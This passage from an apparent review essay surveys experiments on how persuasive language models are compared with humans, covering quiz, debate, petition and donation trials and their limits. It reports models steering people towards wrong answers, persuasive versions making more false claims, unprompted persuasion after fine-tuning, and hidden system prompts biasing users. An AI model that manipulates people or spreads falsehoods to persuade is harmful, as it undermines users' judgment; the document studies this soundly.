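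In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, participants tended to shift towards the side the researchers had told them to argue, rather than towards their opponent's. They may have persuaded themselves. Comparing them with a group that wrote the same kind of arguments with no opponent would have shown how much of the shift came from arguing and how much from the opponent.

### A quiz with money at stake

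*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; Philipp Schoenegger was lead author of an earlier version) tested persuasion during a quiz of ten questions with two options each. Quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human participant, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. To give both sides a reason to try, the study paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Another 180 people took the quiz alone.

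Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. A persuader with no influence would score about 50%, because each persuader was randomly assigned one of the two answers to argue for. Relative to that baseline, Claude had a little under twice the influence of the humans.

People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Among people whose persuader argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a paid human, drops of about 15 and 8 percentage points. Without the solo group, researchers would know that Claude misled people more than humans did, but not how much either lowered accuracy.

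The strangers were weak competition, typing an average of 14 words per chat compared with Claude's 70. The trial shows that Claude can persuade better than paid members of the public in a short exchange, but it doesn't show that Claude could outperform a salesperson.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth, a loss of roughly 1 point per question. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust Claude. Once they had seen it argue for an answer they were confident was wrong, the share of its answers they chose fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. A trial with a single question would have measured an advantage nearly twice the 7.6 points found here.

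Liu and colleagues repeated the quiz with another model, DeepSeek v3, and compared its results with those of the human persuaders in the first trial, using only the types of question that both trials included. DeepSeek's overall lead of about 3 points was not statistically significant, but the model was significantly better at persuading participants to choose wrong answers. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the two trials, so differences between the two groups could account for some of the gap or hide a larger one.

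### Participants who guess the aim

Participants who rate a claim, read an argument for it and then rate it again can easily guess what the researchers are looking for, and some may shift their answer to be helpful. Anthropic raised this possibility about its own trial, along with the opposite one, that people stay close to their first rating.

Even with a control group, some of the measured persuasion may be politeness, because control participants chat about a neutral topic and have no persuader to please. Comparing two persuaders is safer, since both groups can guess the study's aim about equally well.

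*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes a reassuring 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson, with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. But people may feel more pressure to please a partner who has spent ten minutes arguing with them than to give the expected answers on a questionnaire.

Researchers can make the aim harder to guess by showing each person only one condition, as in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025). A participant who sees both a human argument and an AI argument can work out that the study compares the two. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or ask them to guess, because most had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

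At the end of the debate, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they thought their opponent was a human or an AI. About three-quarters of the people who had faced GPT-4 recognized it as an AI, and participants who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its side. Perhaps it is less embarrassing to concede to a machine, or perhaps people who met a strong argument concluded that a machine must have written it. Random assignment can separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that introduced itself as either a human or an AI, and the immediate effects were practically identical.

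Paying participants for correct answers may be the best protection against answers given to be agreeable. In Liu and colleagues' trial, a quiz taker who picked a wrong answer for that reason gave up part of her earnings. Attitudes have no correct answer, so researchers can't pay people to report them honestly. They can measure actions instead, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour don't always match.

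### Why small trials disagree

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined the results of 12 comparisons between models and humans from seven papers, including those by Chen, Liu and Salvi and their colleagues. The comparisons had between 300 and 4,511 participants each, and 17,422 in total. On average, models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If the standard deviation were 30, as in the sample-size example, the difference would be 0.6 points out of 100.

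About 76% of the variation between results was beyond what chance alone would produce, so the studies were probably measuring different things. The meta-analysis tested three possible reasons: the model family, the subject, and whether participants had a conversation or read a fixed message. None explained the disagreement on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation beyond chance. In this combined analysis, conversation had a large advantage over fixed messages, of about half a standard deviation.

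The 82% figure is less impressive than it sounds because an analysis of three features can fit random noise when there are only 12 results, as the meta-analysis warns. The analysis also implies that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

The model and the format also tend to vary together across these trials. Every test of a GPT-3 model used fixed messages, and every test of Claude used conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, with conversations in Salvi and colleagues' political debates and fixed messages in a paper on health stories. The apparent advantage of conversation therefore depends heavily on comparing two papers that also differ in subject. The outcomes measured vary too, from quiz answers to support for policies to ratings of how persuasive a message seemed.

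The figures also depend on which studies qualify. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, covered eight studies and 20,184 participants. Its average was almost the same, at 0.01 standard deviations, but it estimated that 65% of the variation between studies was beyond chance. Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* likewise found no overall difference across 121 experiments, although its AI agents included virtual assistants and robot journalists as well as chatbots.

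Publication bias, where striking results are more likely to be published than dull ones, could distort any of these averages. In the earlier example with 200 people per group, a reader who saw only the significant trials would think that a 1-point difference was about 4 points.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* checked for publication bias in two ways, with conflicting results. Egger's test checks whether small studies get systematically different results from large ones, and it detected such a difference. Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing from the record, and its estimate was zero. The paper concludes that the risk of publication bias is low, which seems too confident because 12 results are very few for either method. Four other studies had to be left out of the meta-analysis because the necessary statistics weren't available.

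### What small trials are good for

Small trials can detect large effects. Under the illustrative assumptions above, fewer than 100 people would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the 12.9 points found in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study. They can also show that a new model is not far more persuasive than the last one. If two groups of 200 people show no difference, the confidence interval runs from about −3.5 to 3.5 points, which rules out a 10-point increase. A developer could run a small trial before each release and run more expensive ones only for models that give cause for concern.

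Small trials also help researchers prepare larger ones. Chen and colleagues ran four pilot studies and read the transcripts to check whether their chatbots were following instructions. Researchers can also use a pilot to measure how widely people's ratings vary and how closely their first and second ratings match. They can then use those numbers instead of guesses in the sample-size formula, before they pay for thousands of participants.

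## Large experiments on attitudes, lasting change and action

Salvi and colleagues' trial left it unclear whether personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive, since each group had only 150 debates. A 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to give a clearer answer. They gave some models information about each participant, such as first rating, reasons for it, age and party, and also trained models to use such details. Across all methods, the information added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Under the illustrative figures from the sample-size example, a trial would need about 28,000 people per group to detect a difference that small.

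So personal data does help, but it made these models only about 5% more persuasive. A small trial could not have established either fact.

Adding participants reduces the noise in a trial's estimate, but it doesn't make the trial's people, topics or setting more like those outside it. An experiment with 77,000 responses can give a very precise estimate for a situation that rarely occurs.

### What made models more persuasive

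Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, collecting 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. They tested how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political issues. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced at the time.

Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. Earlier small trials rarely tested the same model in both formats, so they couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the model. This comparison used the same model for both formats, but people who had a conversation also spent longer on the subject and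 read far more text.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training, and estimated that ten times as much computation adds 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable chatbot, made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were presumably the same size. That is more than the estimated 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computation. A developer could therefore make a chatbot considerably more persuasive in a routine update without meaning to, and a test of the old version wouldn't reveal it.

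The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would persuade the reader. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to open models' initial effect of 7.3 points, but only 0.6 points to commercial models' effect. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

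Cheng and You trained their persuader on a simulated persuadee and did not test it on people. Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained their predictor on changes in real people's ratings, then tested it on other people. With its help, a small Llama model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could do the same with an open model even if the largest commercial models were restricted.

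The prompt also affected how persuasive the model was. In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts. A basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible, while others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or listen before arguing. The most effective prompt told it to supply facts and evidence, and had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The prompts to appeal to moral values and to listen first were less effective than the basic one.

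Prompts that led models to make more factual claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the prompts, not the number of claims. A prompt that leads a model to make more claims may also change the length or tone of its reply, so the claims may not account for the whole gain.

### More claims and more errors

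Many of those factual claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor.

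To test whether the models persuaded people by lying, the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information. It made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models may make false claims because they have to keep producing facts and run out of reliable ones.

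That explanation is a guess. Whether or not it is right, a deployer who tests many versions of a chatbot and keeps the most persuasive one may unintentionally choose a less truthful one.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a model could be if someone combined the best model, prompt, training and personal data. They used part of their data to predict which combinations would work best, then measured the effect of those combinations in 500 conversations. The effect was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. This is the study's best estimate of a worst case, although it rests on far fewer conversations than the main results.

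### The same prompt on newer models

A result from tens of thousands of people may not hold for the next generation of models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 Americans in two experiments. They used Hackenburg and colleagues' facts-and-evidence prompt word for word and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade.

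The facts-and-evidence prompt had no overall advantage over the plain instruction, and it seemed to make GPT models less persuasive. GPT-4.1 raised agreement by 17.1 percentage points with the plain instruction and by 12.7 with the facts-and-evidence prompt. GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Chen and colleagues also report that the prompt helped Claude and Grok, but the evidence for this is weak. In the first experiment, both models gained under 1 point, which is less than the standard error of either estimate. In the second, they gained about 3 points, with even larger standard errors.

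A developer who relied on the 2025 result and tested GPT-5 only with the facts-and-evidence prompt would have measured about half of its persuasive effect. Anyone assessing a new model needs to try several prompts, because the best prompt for the previous model may work poorly on the new one.

The benchmark also compared chatbots with a campaign advertisement. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3. In the team's 2025 experiments, an older Claude model had shown no reliable advantage over such videos. The comparison on their other issue, the minimum wage, is weaker because a technical fault left the advertisement blank. The researchers instead took its effect from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

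Neither comparison accounts for the time involved. The median conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot, so it took much more time and effort than watching a short video. Whether a campaign would gain from replacing its videos depends on how many people would put in that effort.

In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model, with an effect of 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The order was the same on both issues. But the individual estimates are much less certain than a sample of 6,157 people would suggest.

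Claude's estimated effect was 16.7 points on the minimum wage, with a standard error of 1.4, and 19.3 points on immigration, with a standard error of 12.1. Each estimate averages the effect of arguing for a policy and the effect of arguing against it. The standard error is larger for immigration because those two effects were very different, not because there were too few participants. The statistical method treats the two positions as a sample of everything a model might argue. Testing more issues would enlarge that sample, but recruiting another 10,000 people would not. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 707 issues, which is a strength of their study even though each issue had relatively few conversations.

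All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position. Because every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, the people who heard liberal arguments held conservative views on that issue, and vice versa. The gap may therefore reflect differences between the participants, the models or the choice of issues.

### Changing views of presidential candidates

Most people have thought harder about Donald Trump than about college fees for undocumented immigrants. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change views of well-known candidates like him. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election.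 People moved towards the candidate the model supported, even when they had preferred the opponent. The shifts were larger than those usually found for video advertisements.

The American shift was small in absolute terms. In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature*, one reviewer of an early draft, which covered only the United States, described effects of 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. One likely reason is that American voters already knew a lot about both candidates, so a chatbot had little to add. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less well. But the three countries differed in many other ways, and nobody randomly assigned voters to an unfamiliar candidate.

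The reviewers disagreed about how much such a shift matters. One found any effect on views of presidential nominees noteworthy, because people tend to hold those views firmly. Another pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 still supports the same candidate, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. A few people changing sides might swing a close election, whereas many people becoming slightly less enthusiastic would probably change few votes.

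Reviewers also questioned who had taken part. Participants knew that they would be talking to an AI and, according to Nature Asia (2025), that it would try to persuade them. People who agree to this may be unusually open to argument. One reviewer asked how well the online panels represented American voters, and another asked whether people who disliked the conversation had dropped out. Both concerns also apply to the other large experiments.

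One reviewer also objected that the study measured what people said about voting, not what they did. This is hard to avoid because ballots are secret. Public records show whether someone voted, but not for whom.

### Debaters and professional canvassers

The people who competed with models in small trials were mostly strangers typing under a time limit. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested models against much tougher opponents. Their human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific participants to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. Most groups of persuaders competed for a top prize of £1,000. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees, and the first three measured changes in attitude on British policy issues.

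| Persuader | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
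| AI models | A written prompt | 12.9 |

The debaters had even chosen the issues. The coaching tool let 43 of them practise against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They were still about 4 points behind the AI models in the same experiment, and the improvement from coaching was not statistically significant.

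The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. An elite debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to replies of human length at human speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. Under these limits, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

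This is stronger evidence than a correlation between claims and persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the slower model. But the restriction changed the speed, the length and the number of facts together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. The persuadees were also poor at spotting errors. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

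The result applies to typed conversations between strangers. Professional canvassers might do better in person, and people may trust a friend or a doctor more than an unknown chat partner. The platform blocked copying and pasting for everyone, to stop people from using AI-written text. Campaign staff with a file of prepared answers could reply faster than these debaters, which would remove some of the AI's advantage.

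### What remains months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all of their persuadees to a follow-up survey. About two-thirds of those in the first three experiments (2,782 people) rated the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. In this group, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

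Earlier studies had followed people for only a month or so. Around 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month in the 2025 experiments, and about a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' early American results lasted for more than a month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, an initial 12.9 points would fall to about 0.1 points after five months. Hackenburg and colleagues instead found 1.9 points, which suggests that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

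For a political campaign, the timing of a conversation would then matter as much as its quality. A weak persuader who talks to a voter a week before the election could have a larger effect on election day than an excellent one who talked to her the previous winter.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models preregistered for the original experiments and replaced only the ratings, which limited their room to pick a flattering analysis. Still, the confidence interval comes close to zero, so the finding that some of the effect survived could depend on small analytic choices. The finding that most of it disappeared is much more secure.

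A follow-up also helps answer the objection that participants just say what the researchers want to hear. Months later, participants are no longer talking to the persuader and have probably forgotten their earlier ratings. If politeness had caused the whole effect, people who had talked to a persuader should by then give the same answers as the control group.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness or inattention can't easily explain effects that last for months. That is a good reason to think the 1.9 points are real. It is much weaker evidence about the 11 points that disappeared, because this survey can't distinguish a real change of mind that wore off from a polite answer that nobody repeated. A follow-up after a day or two might help to separate them, since the effect of politeness should vanish once the conversation ends, while real persuasion should fade more gradually.

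### From opinions to signatures

Researchers can avoid the problem of polite answers by measuring what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. A model tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, such as one against facial recognition or one for better treatment of pigs on farms. Anyone who agreed could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, accept future emails from the organization behind the petition and sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

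Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. Giving an organization your email address takes more commitment than moving a slider, so politeness is a less convincing explanation here. But the commitment is still small, and people made it within minutes of talking to the persuader.

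The effects on opinions did not predict the effects on signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the increase in support for the petition and the increase in signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy for signatures raised signing by 23.7 points. It let the model choose freely from all the others, which included helping people plan when and how they would act.

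These correlations compare strategies rather than individual people. They mean that a campaign can't identify the best chatbot for collecting signatures by checking which one changes the most minds. They don't rule out that someone who comes to support a cause becomes more likely to sign.

Even that conclusion is uncertain. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. For the 15 combinations, the range is roughly −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also differed little in their effects on signing, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. Another reason for caution is that in the earlier comparison of 317 message tests, messages ranked similarly by their effects on attitudes and on behaviour.

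However, the same 15 combinations were enough to show a strong correlation (0.87) between how much people said they had learned from a conversation and how much their attitudes had changed. There was no such relationship between reported learning and signing.

The researchers' explanation is that persuasion changes some people's attitudes and prompts others to act. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from those who already had. For example, someone may already believe that pigs suffer but never have signed a petition about it.

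If this is right, the usual way of projecting a real-world effect is incomplete, because it counts only people who changed their minds first. It would give a score of zero to a chatbot that changes nobody's mind but gets thousands of existing supporters to sign, donate or vote.

### Donations to charity

In the fourth of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 raised 14.7 pence more per person for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Most of the difference came from larger gifts. Compared with the canvassers, AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points and the average gift among donors by about 13 pence.

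About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations. The difference between the two was 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

A voter's opinion has to last until election day to affect her vote, but a charity keeps a donation even if the donor later loses interest. The original result therefore stands, but the follow-up suggests that the conversation produced one gift and not a regular donor. That difference would matter a lot to a charity that depends on monthly payments, and an experiment with a £1 bonus can't show whether people would keep up a payment from their own bank account.

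The effect on donations also varied between experiments. A conversation raised donations by 4.9 percentage points of the bonus in the first petition experiment, compared with 21.3 for Claude in the Save the Children experiment. The two experiments used different models, prompts and charities, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

### Paid participants who agreed to talk

Hackenburg, Chen and their colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, and Lin and colleagues also used online panels. The British experiments of 2026 paid about £12 an hour. Many of these studies also screened for effort. In 2025, people first had to pass a short writing test, and later experiments excluded those who failed an attention or engagement check.

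When Hackenburg and colleagues weighted their 2025 results to match the British population by age, sex and education, the findings barely changed. They also note that results from earlier experiments on online workers correlated strongly with those from nationally representative samples. They therefore argue that comparisons between models or prompts should carry over to other people, even if the absolute size of the effects doesn't.

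That argument is reasonable, but a representative sample in a survey experiment still includes only people who agreed to answer a survey. Weighting can correct for having too few pensioners, but not for leaving out everyone who would have ignored the invitation to chat.

Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, which is one sign that they were interested. People who have already joined a paid study are therefore willing to talk about politics with an AI for several minutes longer than they have to. None of these experiments measured how many voters would start such a conversation without being paid.

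## Why effects in trials differ from effects in use

Political scientists sort the differences between persuasion trials and ordinary life, such as payment, into four kinds: the people who take part, the treatment they get, the outcome researchers measure, and the setting. Each can make a trial's estimate too high or too low, and several usually differ at once.

A trial's result can carry over well to one use of a model and badly to another. Suppose a model argues for a higher minimum wage in a trial. The result might be a fair guide to the effect of a campaign chatbot that makes the same case to people who answer its texts. It would be a poor guide to what happens when someone asks ChatGPT whether the minimum wage reduces employment. Researchers therefore have to name the situation they want to predict before they can check whether a trial's result holds there. They also have to decide whether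 they need the size of the effect or only its direction, which carries over more easily.

### Who takes part

Relying on volunteers distorts an estimate only if whatever made them volunteer also affects how they respond. Suppose a town has 100 people who like arguing with chatbots and whose views shift by 10 points when they do, and 900 who dislike it and would shift by 2. A trial that recruits only the enthusiasts finds an effect of 10 points, while the average for the whole town is 2.8. But if only those 100 people would answer a campaign's text, 10 points is the right figure for the effect among those who engage. The trial's estimate is misleading when people who are paid to take part respond differently from those who would answer the text without pay.

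A trial can overstate or understate a model's effect in use, depending on who uses the model. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most of them then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. When the model argued that feminism has not gone far enough, a person who started at 8 moved about 1.5 points further than one who started at 2, who had less room to move. A campaign's chatbot probably gets more replies from people who already like the candidate, so a trial with a balanced audience would overstate how far the chatbot changes opinions. The same trial could understate its effect on actions, since most of the extra signatures in the British petition experiments came from people who already supported the cause.

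Researchers can check for this problem within a trial by comparing how different groups respond, such as young and old people or eager and reluctant ones. If the groups respond about equally, it matters less who took part. This only works for traits the researchers measured. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics, adds that such a comparison can't show what causes a difference. A chatbot might persuade older people more because of their age, or because fewer of them have used one before. To study reluctance, researchers could randomly vary the payment for taking part and check whether people who join only for higher pay respond differently.

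### Chatbots with no instruction to persuade

Most of these trials instruct the model to persuade, while most chatbots in use have no such instruction and answer what people ask. A persuasion trial will therefore usually overstate the effect of an everyday conversation, though such conversations still have some effect.

For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and assigned each person one of 12 topics, such as tax, voting rules or how chatbots should behave. The topics covered 65 policy proposals. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and the rest chatted with a model about travel. The researchers encouraged people to treat the model as a discussion partner and didn't tell the model to argue for anything.

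About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for political questions and 1.30 points for questions about AI. These averages measure the size of each person's change in either direction, with nothing subtracted for the control group. They are therefore not comparable to the effects of models that were trying to persuade, though they look as large. If half the participants had gone up by a point and half had gone down by a point, the average would be 1 and the persuasive effect would be zero. The models shifted views significantly compared with the travel chats, but Hewitt and colleagues describe the changes as modest next to those in trials that instruct models to persuade.

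They also compared the shifts with those in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and debate in small groups. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with a model. No such pattern appeared among people who had talked about travel. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests the models moved people in roughly the direction informed debate would have. The resemblance was incomplete, though, because the polls brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together and the conversations did not.

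Frantzi and colleagues found a clearer lean on their single topic. With no assigned position, GPT-4o moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", compared with people who had only recorded their own views. It moved them 0.96 points when told to hold that position, and 0.38 points the other way when told to hold the opposite one. So GPT-4o had about as much influence without an assigned position as it had when defending the view it seemed less suited to defend.

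GPT-4o also argued differently for the two sides. Another model read the transcripts and judged that GPT-4o had addressed the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it when it was defending "not far enough", but only 25% when it was defending "too far". This could reflect a bias in the model, or good arguments for "too far" may be scarcer. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and another model or topic might show no such difference. Still, a trial that tests only one side of an issue can give a badly wrong estimate of how persuasive a model is on the other.

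*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that voters were up to 5 percentage points more likely to share a model's position after talking with it to find information. It also explains that researchers could miss such an effect if they expect every opinion to move left. A model that is liberal on average may be conservative on climate change, so they would be combining shifts in opposite directions and might find no effect. To avoid this, researchers need to measure the model's position on each issue before they start.

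User ratings won't reveal this kind of influence. In Frantzi and colleagues' trial, flattery and avoidance of disagreement had no detectable link to changes in opinion, but people who got more of this behavior felt that the model agreed with them and found it more persuasive. In *DeliberationBench*, participants rated GPT-5 well below DeepSeek's model, yet the two had similar effects on people's views. A deployer that monitors only satisfaction could therefore overlook a chatbot that steadily changes users' opinions.

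### Changes after testing

A deployer can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally can't see. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly added a line to each participant's messages, such as an instruction to respond as a radical left Democrat. Talking with these chatbots influenced participants' opinions on obscure subjects, including a wildlife law from 1900. A trial of the same model without the hidden line would not have measured this influence.

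A chatbot in daily use may also have information about a user's politics from earlier conversations, whereas the model in a trial usually starts with no information about the participant. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested whether this matters with 7,500 scripted conversations, in which the users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity that they mentioned before asking a question. Claude refused to answer most of these users. It engaged more with conservatives, but its answers did not move towards their views. A trial that tells the model nothing about its participants tests only one of the many treatments that users get. The audit also points out that a company can change its chatbot's answers without notice.

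Further training can change a model too. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) gave a model extra training on examples of persuasion about harmless topics. Afterwards, it was more likely to try to persuade people about controversial and harmful topics without being asked. If this holds more widely, a chatbot trained to sell phone contracts might also try to change people's views on vaccines. Chang and colleagues measured only how often the model tried to persuade, not whether it succeeded.

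Safeguards work in the opposite direction, because a product that refuses to discuss an election will have less effect than the same model in a trial where researchers wrote the instructions. To catch changes of either kind, a developer could repeat a short trial on the public product every few months and record the model version and system prompt each time.

### What researchers measure

Persuasion can affect people's ratings right after a conversation differently from their later behavior, in size and direction. Cao and Athey (2024) ran a field experiment with 14,000 registered American voters in the two weeks before a midterm election. Their treatment raised trust in elections by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. They suggest that people who trusted the election more felt less need to vote. A campaign trying to raise turnout would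 have counted the treatment as a success if it had relied on a survey alone.

The petition experiments also showed a mismatch between attitudes and actions. Effects on opinion fade, so a rating taken immediately after a conversation overstates the conversation's influence on a distant election. Researchers can check for these problems by recording the action itself for at least some participants and testing whether the treatments that change ratings also change behaviour.

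### Attention, rivals and warnings

Trials overestimate how persuasive a model would be in use because they guarantee it an audience and exclude other influences. Participants hear one side of an issue for several minutes, then give their opinion before anyone can respond. During a campaign, the same person might see an opposing advertisement that evening and talk to a sceptical friend the next day. Researchers can make trials somewhat more realistic by letting participants leave freely, showing them a reply from the other side or waiting a few days before asking for their opinion again.

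What people have heard about AI also affects how easily it persuades them. In the studies reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a short warning before a model tried to change their minds, and the warning made them harder to persuade.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested warnings about ChatGPT's political bias on 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an economic question. Some of them read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party. People who read a warning were less persuaded by ChatGPT. Accusations like these already circulate in public, and if they become more common, trials run before then will overstate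 how persuasive the same model is.

People may also object to a campaign's use of AI before they read any of its messages. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each participant named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to people like them. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said a human or an AI chatbot would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

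On seven-point scales, people in the United States and the United Kingdom rated AI outreach a little over half a point less acceptable than human outreach, and judged the organization behind it about half a point more harshly. They were also more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns, but they were no less willing to take part in the conversation (the estimated differences were 0.02 points in the US and −0.03 in the UK). An intention to persuade also bothered people, and it made them feel their freedom was threatened far more than the use of AI did.

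These results give little reason to expect that people will refuse to talk to a campaign's chatbot just because it is a chatbot. They do suggest that a campaign could win over a few people who reply while annoying many who don't, and persuasion trials don't measure that annoyance. However, nobody in the survey received a message. Average willingness to take part was close to the middle of the scale in both countries, but only a small percentage of people answer real campaign texts, so stated willingness is a poor guide to how many will take part.

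### The record from human persuasion

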